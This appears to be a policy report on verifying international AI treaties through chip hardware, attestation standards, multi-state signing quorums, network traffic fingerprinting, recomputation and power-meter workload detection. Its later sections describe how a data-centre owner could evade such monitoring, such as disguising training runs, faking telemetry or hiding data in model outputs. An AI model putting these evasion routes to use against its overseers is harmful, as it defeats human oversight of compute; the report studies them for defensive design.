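A proof also applies only to the design it describes. If someone added the Ibex back door after the design was finished, the chip would be compromised even though every proof about the original design remained valid. Chips therefore still need physical inspection even when their designs have been formally verified.

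### Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a design helps attackers as well as reviewers. Huang explains that Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, gives a chip a lower score if public source code makes a flaw easier to find and exploit. Banks and governments usually insist on certification, so makers have a strong reason to keep their security chips closed.

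The same problem affects the enclosure around a flexHEG. According to Petrie and Aarne, the makers of the highest-rated tamper-responsive devices publish little about how the devices work, probably because secrecy is common practice in hardware security, where attackers have a greater advantage than in cryptography. A fully open flexHEG could not rely on that secrecy.

Keeping a chip's design secret mostly makes the first attack more expensive. That may deter a thief with a small budget, but a state can afford to reverse-engineer a chip and then use what it learns on every chip of that type. Google's researchers defeated AMD's signature check even though the design was not public. Publishing the design is therefore likely to reduce security only modestly against the opponents that matter most for a treaty.

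Two recent cases involved Donjon, the security team of the wallet maker Ledger. Tropic Square gave Donjon its TROPIC01 chip to audit, although Ledger competes with Trezor, which uses the chip. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) reported in June that Donjon had used a laser to bypass the chip's check on its boot firmware, under very specific laboratory conditions. According to Trezor (2026), the attack exposed some of the chip's secrets, and Tropic Square's engineers then worked out how to extract another. Trezor said its customers' funds were safe.

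A month later, The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026) reported that Donjon had reset the passwords on cards made by Tangem, another wallet company. Tangem's firmware ran on a chip with a high security certification, EAL6+. Tangem replied that the attack required expensive equipment, expertise and possession of the card. Two cases are too few to show whether open or closed chips are safer, but neither publication nor certification prevented a skilled team from succeeding with a laser.

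A more practical objection is that few people will read an open design. OpenTitan has had more than 275 contributors, but they helped build the chip, so they are not independent auditors. Huang asks what a banker would do with a chip's source code. Most users would do nothing with it, so the benefit depends on a few capable people choosing to examine it.

Outsiders sometimes find possible flaws in open hardware designs. After looking through the Baochip-1x code, a reader commented on Huang's post about the chip that one encryption circuit seemed to use a protective technique that researchers showed in 2005 to be insecure. Huang had not designed or reviewed that circuit and thought the criticism was probably right. Crossbar, which supplied the circuit, later published a response explaining its design choices. This exchange was possible only because the code was public, but a treaty would need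 a more dependable way to review designs than blog comments.

Professional review may matter more than public access. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan with Google and lowRISC. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks on engineering and production chips using lasers and precise measurements of the signals the chips give off. The institute could have done much of this work on a closed chip under a confidentiality agreement. A treaty might therefore be able to rely on a closed guard if every party's experts had full access to the design and to chips they had chosen themselves.

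The maker of a closed design decides who gets access, what they may publish, and whether they get access again after the next update. OpenTitan's design and catalogue of laboratory tests are public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat Fraunhofer AISEC's work without Google's permission.

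## Could rival states accept the same hardware?

The freedom to test an open chip does not give a country a say in how the chip would be used under a treaty. The demand that hardware "fit international frameworks" therefore has a technical part and a political part. Technical standards let equipment from different countries work together and let laboratories test it in the same way. Political agreements determine which rules the equipment applies, who may change them, and what happens to a state that breaks them. Technical standards of this kind have existed for years, but no political agreement yet specifies a device.

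### What the technical standards settle

The nearest thing to a common vocabulary for attestation is the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It distinguishes three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In WhatsApp's system, Meta's server is the attester, and the phone is both verifier and relying party. Under a treaty, a data centre could send its evidence to one international verifier that every government relied on. The architecture also allows Washington and Beijing to each run a verifier, apply different policies to the same evidence, and reach opposite conclusions.

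A verifier also needs information from other parties, including endorsements, such as a chipmaker's certificate for a chip's key, and reference values, such as the hashes of acceptable software. A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* concerns a shared format for this information. A common format would make it easier for one treaty body to check chips from several vendors, but the vendors would still supply the endorsements.

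Engineers from rival countries can work together on technical standards for attestation. *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2020), an early draft, had contributors from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei, a year after the United States put Huawei under export restrictions. Agreeing on who should act as the verifier is much harder than agreeing on terminology.

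ISO/IEC 11889 is the international standard for the Trusted Platform Module, the small security chip found in most PCs. It defines which commands the module accepts and how the module records measurements and signs reports. It doesn't cover which software is acceptable, which manufacturers to trust, or what a GPU beside the module is computing.

China has its own equivalent of the trusted platform module, called the trusted cryptography module, which uses Chinese algorithms for signatures, hashes and encryption (SM2, SM3 and SM4). A related Chinese design, the trusted platform control module, checks the start-up firmware before the main processor runs it. The current international specification lets makers support the Chinese algorithms, so one chip could in principle serve both markets. But changing the signature algorithm doesn't address the main worry, that whoever generated the chip's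 keys might have kept a copy.

Common Criteria, the certification standard that discourages makers from publishing their designs, comes closest to making one country's test results count in another. Laboratories give a product an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, based on how thoroughly they examined it. Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates for levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that members have developed together for one type of product, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, dates these terms to September 2014.

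A more demanding certificate without such a profile counts as level 2. A chip like the one in Tangem's cards, certified at EAL6+, could therefore get credit abroad for only a fraction of the testing it had passed. An earlier version of the arrangement, published by Common Criteria, also let a member decline to recognise a certificate if the product would protect classified information. So governments accepted each other's tests mostly where the stakes were modest, and the stakes would be very high for hardware used to enforce a treaty on frontier AI.

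*Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), lists 28 signatories. They include India and Pakistan, which is mildly encouraging, but not China or Russia.

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IETF attestation architecture | Roles, and how evidence moves between them | Who fills each role, and what counts as acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 11889 | Commands and functions of a security module | Who makes the module and holds its keys; what the AI chip does |
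| Common Criteria | How laboratories test a product's security claims | Whether the claims suit a treaty; recognition by China and Russia |
| China's trusted-computing standards | Chinese modules and algorithms | Whether other countries would trust the makers |

### What governments have said about hardware

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, is the most direct treatment of this question from a UN body. The Board thought hardware checks particularly attractive where rivals can't find a third party they all trust. It wrote that hardware used between rivals would need better ways to detect and respond to tampering, and that several countries would have to audit the components together to build confidence that they had no back doors.

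The Board found no consensus on whether states could use such hardware to check one another. The most optimistic experts thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible, and these views are too far apart to be much use for planning. The brief suggests starting with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify. David Dalrymple, who proposed flexHEG, reviewed the brief, so it is not an independent check on his proposal. It represents the views of the Board's scientists, not the UN's.

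Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is more prominent but less specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

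None of the four mentions chips. Hardware could help people step in or help experts check a developer's claims, but so could inspections and ordinary law. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could be more concrete. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek the international agreement before passing its own AI law, so there is no British statute to use as a model. Agreement looks hard to reach even without hardware requirements. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, describes a plan that has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable.

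### Who would hold the keys

Any agreement that used enforcement hardware would have to say whose signature the chips obey. There are four main candidates.

A single state could hold the keys, most likely the United States, because its companies design the leading chips. This is the simplest arrangement, and it may be enough for export controls, where the exporting country already decides who can buy. It is very unlikely to work for a treaty. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency operates with the consent of its members and can't switch off a nuclear plant remotely. A country that accepted American control over its AI chips would give up more than it does to nuclear inspectors.

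The vendor holds the keys today because it signs the firmware. Foreign governments would see that as much the same as control by the vendor's home government, as China's reaction to the H20 showed.

The chip's owner could hold the keys, but then the hardware can't force the owner to do anything. It can still help the owner prove claims to others, though the owner can stop cooperating at any time.

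The remaining option is a quorum, in which any *k* of *n* signatories can change the rules, as under flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses this option in the most detail.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller countries each hold one key, and a chip accepts new rules if any three of them sign. Ten different groups of three could each change the rules without the other two keyholders. For example, the United States, the EU and India could adopt a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China.

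To stop them, China would have to persuade two of the other signatories to refuse too, because blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 = 3 parties. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few, because if only two refuse, the other three are enough to sign.)

A major power would probably not accept a system in which three other states could outvote it on the rules for its own computers. Aarne and Petrie expect such states to insist on a veto, so they focus on a small group of approvers who must all sign. The drawback is that the approver least worried about the risks can then block new rules. Smaller countries could share one seat, as in the example, to give them a reason to join.

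Signatories may also go silent because of a war, a change of government, a lost key or an unrelated dispute, which has the same effect on the chips as a refusal. If one or two of the five stop responding, the rest can still change the rules, although with two missing they must be unanimous. If three stop responding, nobody can change the rules. Because flexHEG updates are meant to expire, every chip would then lock or fall back to a restricted mode when its current update ran out.

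Requiring more signatures protects against stolen keys but makes this kind of deadlock more likely. The table assumes a 10% chance that each signatory fails to respond when an update is due and a separate 10% chance that a thief obtains each key.

| Signatures needed | How many can block | Chance of deadlock through silence | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
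| 4 of 5 | Any two | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | 41% | 0.001% |

These figures treat the signatories as independent, which is generous. A crisis that silenced one member of an alliance might well silence the others.

To prevent a lockout, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the current rules without changing them. If any two of the five could sign an extension, the chips would lock only if four were silent, and on the same assumptions the chance of a lockout falls to about 0.05%. But two allies could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Attestation of the firmware version would expose this on chips known to inspectors, but not on chips that a government had reported as lost.

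It would be even worse if a state found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign anything and let everyone else's chips lock. If every state must sign, one such state could do this alone unless the others could extend the old rules.

Nobody has built a prototype of joint signing for training runs. The open questions Ansari lists include how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, and what to do when a signatory doesn't respond.

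### Checking without locking

States could avoid much of this by using the hardware only for verification, without giving any quorum the power to turn off anyone's chips. Each government would prove that it was following the rules, and the others would respond by ordinary means if it stopped.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the hardware verified compliance than if it enforced the rules, even though a government can leave a verification scheme whenever it likes. Under verification, if one side quits openly or is caught cheating, the other can immediately do the same, so the first side gains only a small lead. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to defeat them gets a longer head start, because its rivals must first remove the restrictions on their own chips.

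They support this with a simple model of two blocs, each deciding whether to stay in the agreement or race for dominance. A bloc might value winning the race 1.5 times as highly as the present balance of power, and have a 75% chance of winning if it defects first. Aarne and Petrie find that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could then be enough to keep both sides in. The arithmetic is easy to check. If staying is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, defecting is worth

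0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about break-even, so a government that considers catastrophe even slightly worse than losing should stay. The result is sensitive to the assumed prize, however. If winning is worth twice the status quo, the risk of catastrophe has to reach about 33% before staying is the better choice. The model also assumes that the agreement removes the risk completely, which no real one would.

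Aarne and Petrie prefer enforcement in one situation, where breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage before others had time to respond. They didn't find this plausible in April 2025, but whether it is depends on how quickly a lead in AI could turn into military or economic power, and governments may disagree about that.

### Hardware that each side builds

Even a perfect voting rule is useless if one bloc suspects the other of tampering with the device. The collaborative solution is for the blocs to design the device together and make every participant justify each design choice. A back door is harder to insert if its designer has to explain the circuit to a suspicious colleague. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can't prove a physical barrier's strength the way they can prove that a circuit's logic is correct.

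If the two sides won't cooperate that closely, each could build its own security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side would need to trust only its own processor. The two sides could also nest their enclosures. Doubling the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the system's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable. As with the three-guard design, the drawback is that either side could sabotage the device, since a wrong output from either processor would lock it.

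Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, so both would want to make the enclosures strong. Swapping wouldn't work for the processors inside, because the bloc that designed them could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival.

To monitor the factories, Aarne and Petrie also propose resident staff from each bloc, cameras, and manufacturing equipment that an international official must unlock before it can produce a different design. Testers would examine about one device in 1,000, and customers would receive random devices so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a cheat needed to alter only 30, as in Gloria Z's data centre, the chance would be 3%. Sampling is a reasonable defence against large-scale tampering,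 but for smaller numbers the parties would depend on the other safeguards.

### Thirty years of trying to measure a warhead

Nuclear arms control has already needed a measuring device that both sides could trust. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, this was partly because they were a good proxy for a country's ability to strike, and partly because it was difficult to verify the dismantling of warheads without leaking their designs.

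A warhead gives off radiation that can identify it, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets about how it works. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on "information barriers", which take the measurement, keep it hidden and show only a pass or a fail. The country being inspected has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that country hasn't rigged the result. An AI company proving that a secret training run was legal would be in almost the same position as the country being inspected.

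The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices, as did Britain and Norway. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after about thirty years nobody had produced a widely accepted device, and none had satisfied both host and inspector. Kütt and Glaser attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Designers had aimed for simplicity but mostly failed to achieve it. One American system used five computers, and a successor ran a version of Windows XP.

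Their own solution was to use an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. It was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined this kind of warhead inspection, so its engineers had no reason to sabotage one. A chip this limited also leaves little room for hidden software, and hobbyists have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs.

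The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, and compares the result with a template from an item known to be genuine. If *M*ᵢ is the count in group *i* and *T*ᵢ the count in the template, it calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

and fails the item if the total is above a limit that the parties have agreed on. Kütt and Glaser tested a cobalt source 150 times and the same source with a little caesium added another 150 times. The scores for the two were clearly separate, and each test took two or three minutes.

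This is good evidence that an old processor can do the job, but it doesn't establish that two governments would accept it. The tests used laboratory sources in place of warheads. The detector cards were new and included a commercial power module. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or unaltered. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into using X-rays for this.

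The approach only partly carries over to AI. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, encrypting an H100's traffic with neighbouring chips takes about 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, which would require more than 67 million 6502 processors running at one million clock cycles per second. An old processor could plausibly handle small, infrequent jobs, such as checking the signatures on a rule change, but modern circuits would still have to act on the result.

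The history suggests that rival states are unlikely to agree quickly on a complex device, but they may be able to agree on a treaty without one. The superpowers limited their arsenals for decades without a trusted warhead detector by counting objects that were easier to see.

### What chip buyers could gain and lose

Supporters of hardware checks argue that they would allow more trade. At present, a government worried about how a foreign buyer will use AI chips has little choice but to allow the sale or ban it. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that built-in verification would make it feasible to export chips broadly while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. Its author, who helped write the flexHEG reports, proposes a three-year, $30 million public programme to develop the technology in the open. The essay compares verification to the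 odometer, which helped the used-car market grow by showing buyers how far a car had travelled. The comparison also points to the risk of tampering, since dishonest sellers have long wound odometers back.

The argument is serious for countries that American export rules now exclude or limit, because a chip with conditions could be better for them than no chip. It is much weaker for countries that can already buy chips without conditions, because they would be asked to give something up for the benefit of the seller's government.

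The most obvious danger is that one country could use the conditions to shut down other countries' chips remotely. Its government could withhold licences over a tariff dispute as well as over a suspected weapons project. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. This would protect buyers well against political pressure, but it would let one lenient state keep a violator's chips running.

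Verification alone poses a smaller surveillance risk, provided the device reports only what its owner chooses to prove. The owner can then refuse an illegal demand, but a government could punish the refusal, so the protection depends on the law as much as on the hardware. Like Shavit and CNAS, Aarne and Petrie would exempt personal devices, and they note that governments intent on surveillance already have many other tools.

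The rules could also favour established companies. If approved chips exchange data only with other approved chips, a new manufacturer can't sell to existing data centres until the signatories accept its product. A signatory whose own companies dominate the market has a reason to delay approval. Open specifications would let competitors build compatible parts, but commercial security features are often so closely tied to a vendor's other technology that governments would struggle to require other manufacturers to copy them.

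Buyers who dislike these conditions can buy chips elsewhere. China discouraged its companies from using the H20 over a suspected back door, and an openly announced switch would give them a stronger reason to avoid the chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's chip development. A state that makes its own chips can also leave a hardware agreement by producing unrestricted ones. This would happen gradually, and Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But the agreement would cover less of the world's computing power each time a customer moved to an unrestricted supplier.

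### The least mature tools are the ones a treaty needs

Ansari matched the taxonomy's 20 mechanisms to the situations in which governments might use them. A government regulating its own companies can do a lot with billing records, identity checks on cloud customers, and the power to suspend accounts. It can order a company to cooperate, and courts can punish the company for lying. A treaty body has neither advantage, so it needs stronger technical evidence, and most of the mechanisms that could provide that evidence don't exist yet.

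| Mechanism | What a treaty would use it for | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Checking a limit on training | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Showing how a developer produced a model | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Proving compliance without revealing secrets | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Stopping chips that break the rules | Requires R&D |
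| Joint signatures to start training | Preventing one state from acting alone | Speculative |
| Supply-chain controls | Finding and limiting undeclared chip production | Partly deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Checking declared sites | Deployable now |

Harack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a different method. They judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could immediately verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. Their forecast is fairly credible because they assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. However, it depends on an effort that governments have not made.

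The delay matters because hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari estimated that the leverage this gives might last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. On CNAS's schedule, a programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, when the leverage might already be gone. Both sets of dates are rough, but they leave little time to negotiate who holds the keys.

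Ansari therefore advised governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded. In the meantime, they could agree on common chip registries, identity checks for cloud customers, and security specifications. Physical inspection is the main exception to the mismatch, since a treaty would need it and inspectors could start today. It is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring, but inspectors can count the chips in a building without having to trust the hardware.

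## What can be checked without trusting any chip?

Inspectors need more than a count of the chips in a data centre to find out what those chips are computing. Inspectors could measure the data centre with their own devices and rerun some of its work on other computers. Researchers tested several parts of this approach in 2026, mostly on single GPUs or in simulation.

### Six layers, one of them inside the chip

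A verifier must establish that declared work happened as described, that the declared models meet the rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no secret data centres exist. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check, which they call layers, and only one relies on security features in the AI chips.

| Layer | What it could establish | Main weakness |
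|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What the chips ran, and whether the models meet the rules | The flaws and untrusted suppliers described earlier |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between machines fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all of the chips' activity | Someone has to rerun work on separate, trusted computers |
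| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any of the four | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Any of the four | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. For now, they expect states could get around the three technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest.

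Separate devices have two practical advantages over features inside the AI chip. Designers can make them simple and secure without slowing the chip down, and replacing a flawed power meter costs far less than replacing the GPUs it monitors.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a network tap. Hidden computation is of little use to an owner who can't get the results out of the building, so the design would route all traffic between the data centre's internal network and the outside world through a gateway, usually just inside the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. The gateway would give the verifier a hash of the traffic, and the owner would keep the readable version.

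An outgoing packet would go through these steps:

1. A device called a warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could have used to carry a message.
2. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that its timing can't carry a message either.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hash passes through a timing device controlled by the owner and then goes to the verifier.

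The first step matters because even trivial choices can carry information. If a sender can choose between two port numbers for each connection and makes 1,000 connections a second, it can send about 10 megabytes a day through those choices. The warden replaces such choices with random numbers. To prevent either side from controlling these numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

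The two sides check each other's equipment with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and send a copy down a second fibre, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The owner uses one splitter to confirm that only correct hashes reach the verifier. The verifier uses another to confirm that the owner's timing device hasn't changed the hashes.

Later, the verifier picks a hash at random and asks the owner to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the first two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The owner sends both prompts and both answers to a separate facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the original.

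Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 GPUs sending each token in its own 200-byte message, the owner would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage could reduce it by orders of magnitude. Each hash also has to cover enough text that the verifier can't work out the text by guessing. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify it by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens.

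Nobody has built the gateway, though its parts exist and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to timestamp trades. A software simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000-GPU example would need about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months.

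The largest identified gap is in the model's own answers. Checks that tolerate small rounding differences leave the owner some freedom to choose between words, enough to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The owner could also send a message by faking hardware failures, but only at about one kilobit a day. Radio signals, power lines and heat could bypass the gateway, so somebody would have to secure the building.

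The gateway also doesn't stop hidden work inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show the owner had no spare capacity for it, but that follows only if the declared work nearly fills the machines. An owner who reported that half its GPUs were idle could pass every check and still train a model on those GPUs.

### Rerunning a random sample

Recomputation works best if the rerun gives exactly the same result. GPU results can differ because computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a GPU may add numbers in a different order when its settings change. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are nearly always predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software, model, division of work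 between GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions used operations that add results in whatever order they become available.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. In tests on the main parts of a small language model, it reproduced every intermediate value that was compared. A verifier could therefore check a GPU's work without owning a GPU.

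The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip inspections. If 0.1% of an owner's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya calculated that about three server CPUs could run these checks in a day, not counting the extra work of imitating a GPU. Including that work would multiply the number of CPUs by at least ten, but 30 is still very few.

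Rounding could expose extra work an owner added to a declared batch, because changing the batch size often changes the last digits of the other results. This fails in some cases, such as when the model is processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

These results cover running a model, not training one. Training software more often uses the unpredictable kind of addition, although developers can choose alternatives. Baker and colleagues also warn that an owner might fake a training record that passes partial reruns, so the verifier would need further tests. The main limit is that sampling can only find false records, so it misses any job the owner never recorded.

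### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification could catch unrecorded jobs, because training and ordinary use load a chip differently. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion, but several studies have since done so.

In June, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a classifier could detect training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, using readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power and temperature. They then tested 20 families of disguise. In the hardest test, the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, and one tactic was to train only while a copy of that version did not flag the activity. The improved classifier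 caught 43–87% of such disguises when its training data had not included that type. But the owner's software reports the readings and could falsify them, so this method still needs trustworthy hardware in the chip.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. Their classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had been given no examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, which mixed ordinary use with training of a small add-on to the model, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power when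 a model updates its weights raised this to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a detector that was trained only on permitted work and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

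This method depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector didn't catch any of the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and they would need one for every kind of work the owner declares, which could be difficult at a data centre that serves many models.

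All of these results come from single GPUs or small groups. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the main supply of a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. A program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site.

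Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a much lower false-alarm rate. In small experiments, a developer using this disguise also needed 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. The method is promising, but nobody has tried it on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

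### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

A meter could also check whether total energy use matches the declared work, but the energy needed for one operation varies greatly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranging from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for simple 8-bit arithmetic to 19.5 for demanding 32-bit arithmetic.

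Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, which uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier has to allow for 2.19, so an owner who does the work at 1.10 has enough energy left for about two hidden 8-bit operations, at 0.51 picojoules each, for every declared one.

The owner also needs time on the machine to run them. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity and hidden work fills the other 58%, in a format that runs twice as fast:

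0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in 16-bit arithmetic. A real owner might not reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

Further restrictions, including rerunning the declared work, reduced the limit to 5.9%. That is still about 20 times the 0.3% that a strict treaty could allow in Gloria Z's data centre. It is also enough to perform 10^24 operations there in about 20 days at full speed.

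### Memory challenges and inspections

A memory challenge could test whether a supposedly idle chip is really idle. The verifier has the chip fill its memory with specified data, then sends it queries about that data with a short deadline. If a hidden model occupies half of an H100's 80 gigabytes, the chip can't store all the data, so its responses should be late or wrong. But the owner could move the model to a neighbouring chip in about 0.04 seconds, so the verifier would have to challenge all the chips at once and without warning. The challenge would also interrupt legitimate work.

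*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for timing and memory signals that remain useful when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its server. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such tests still run on the owner's hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips, because developers could train a model across many small sites instead.

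They also favour a physical version of the bandwidth limits described earlier. Inspectors would check that each group of, say, 128 chips had only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough for a model's answers but not for training data. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and four bytes per token, the group's answers would need about one megabyte per second. Sending out a 200-gigabyte model update at that speed would take more than two days. One group could still train a model alone, but with each chip running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second, it would take about 226 days to reach 10^24 operations.

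### Compared with control inside the chip

| Method | Readiness | What the owner has to reveal | How the owner might cheat | Prevents or reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fingerprinting | Design only | Hashes, and readable samples to the recomputation site | Hide data in answers, or use another channel | Reveals, and makes it harder to remove results |
| Recomputation | Shown for running models, not training | Models, prompts and answers, to the recomputation site | Leave jobs off the record | Reveals |
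| Memory challenges | Early research | Very little | Move data before the challenge | Reveals |
| Workload classification | Tested on single GPUs and small groups | Electrical or chip readings | Disguise training, or corrupt the reference recording | Reveals |
| Total energy use | Meters exist, but the limit is loose | Energy use | Do declared work cheaply | Reveals |
| Inspections | Available now | The site and its equipment | Hide or move chips | Reveals; bandwidth limits can slow a breach |
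| Licences and flexHEG | About a year for firmware; several years for flexHEG | Little, if the device works as intended | Tamper with the chip or steal keys | Can prevent |

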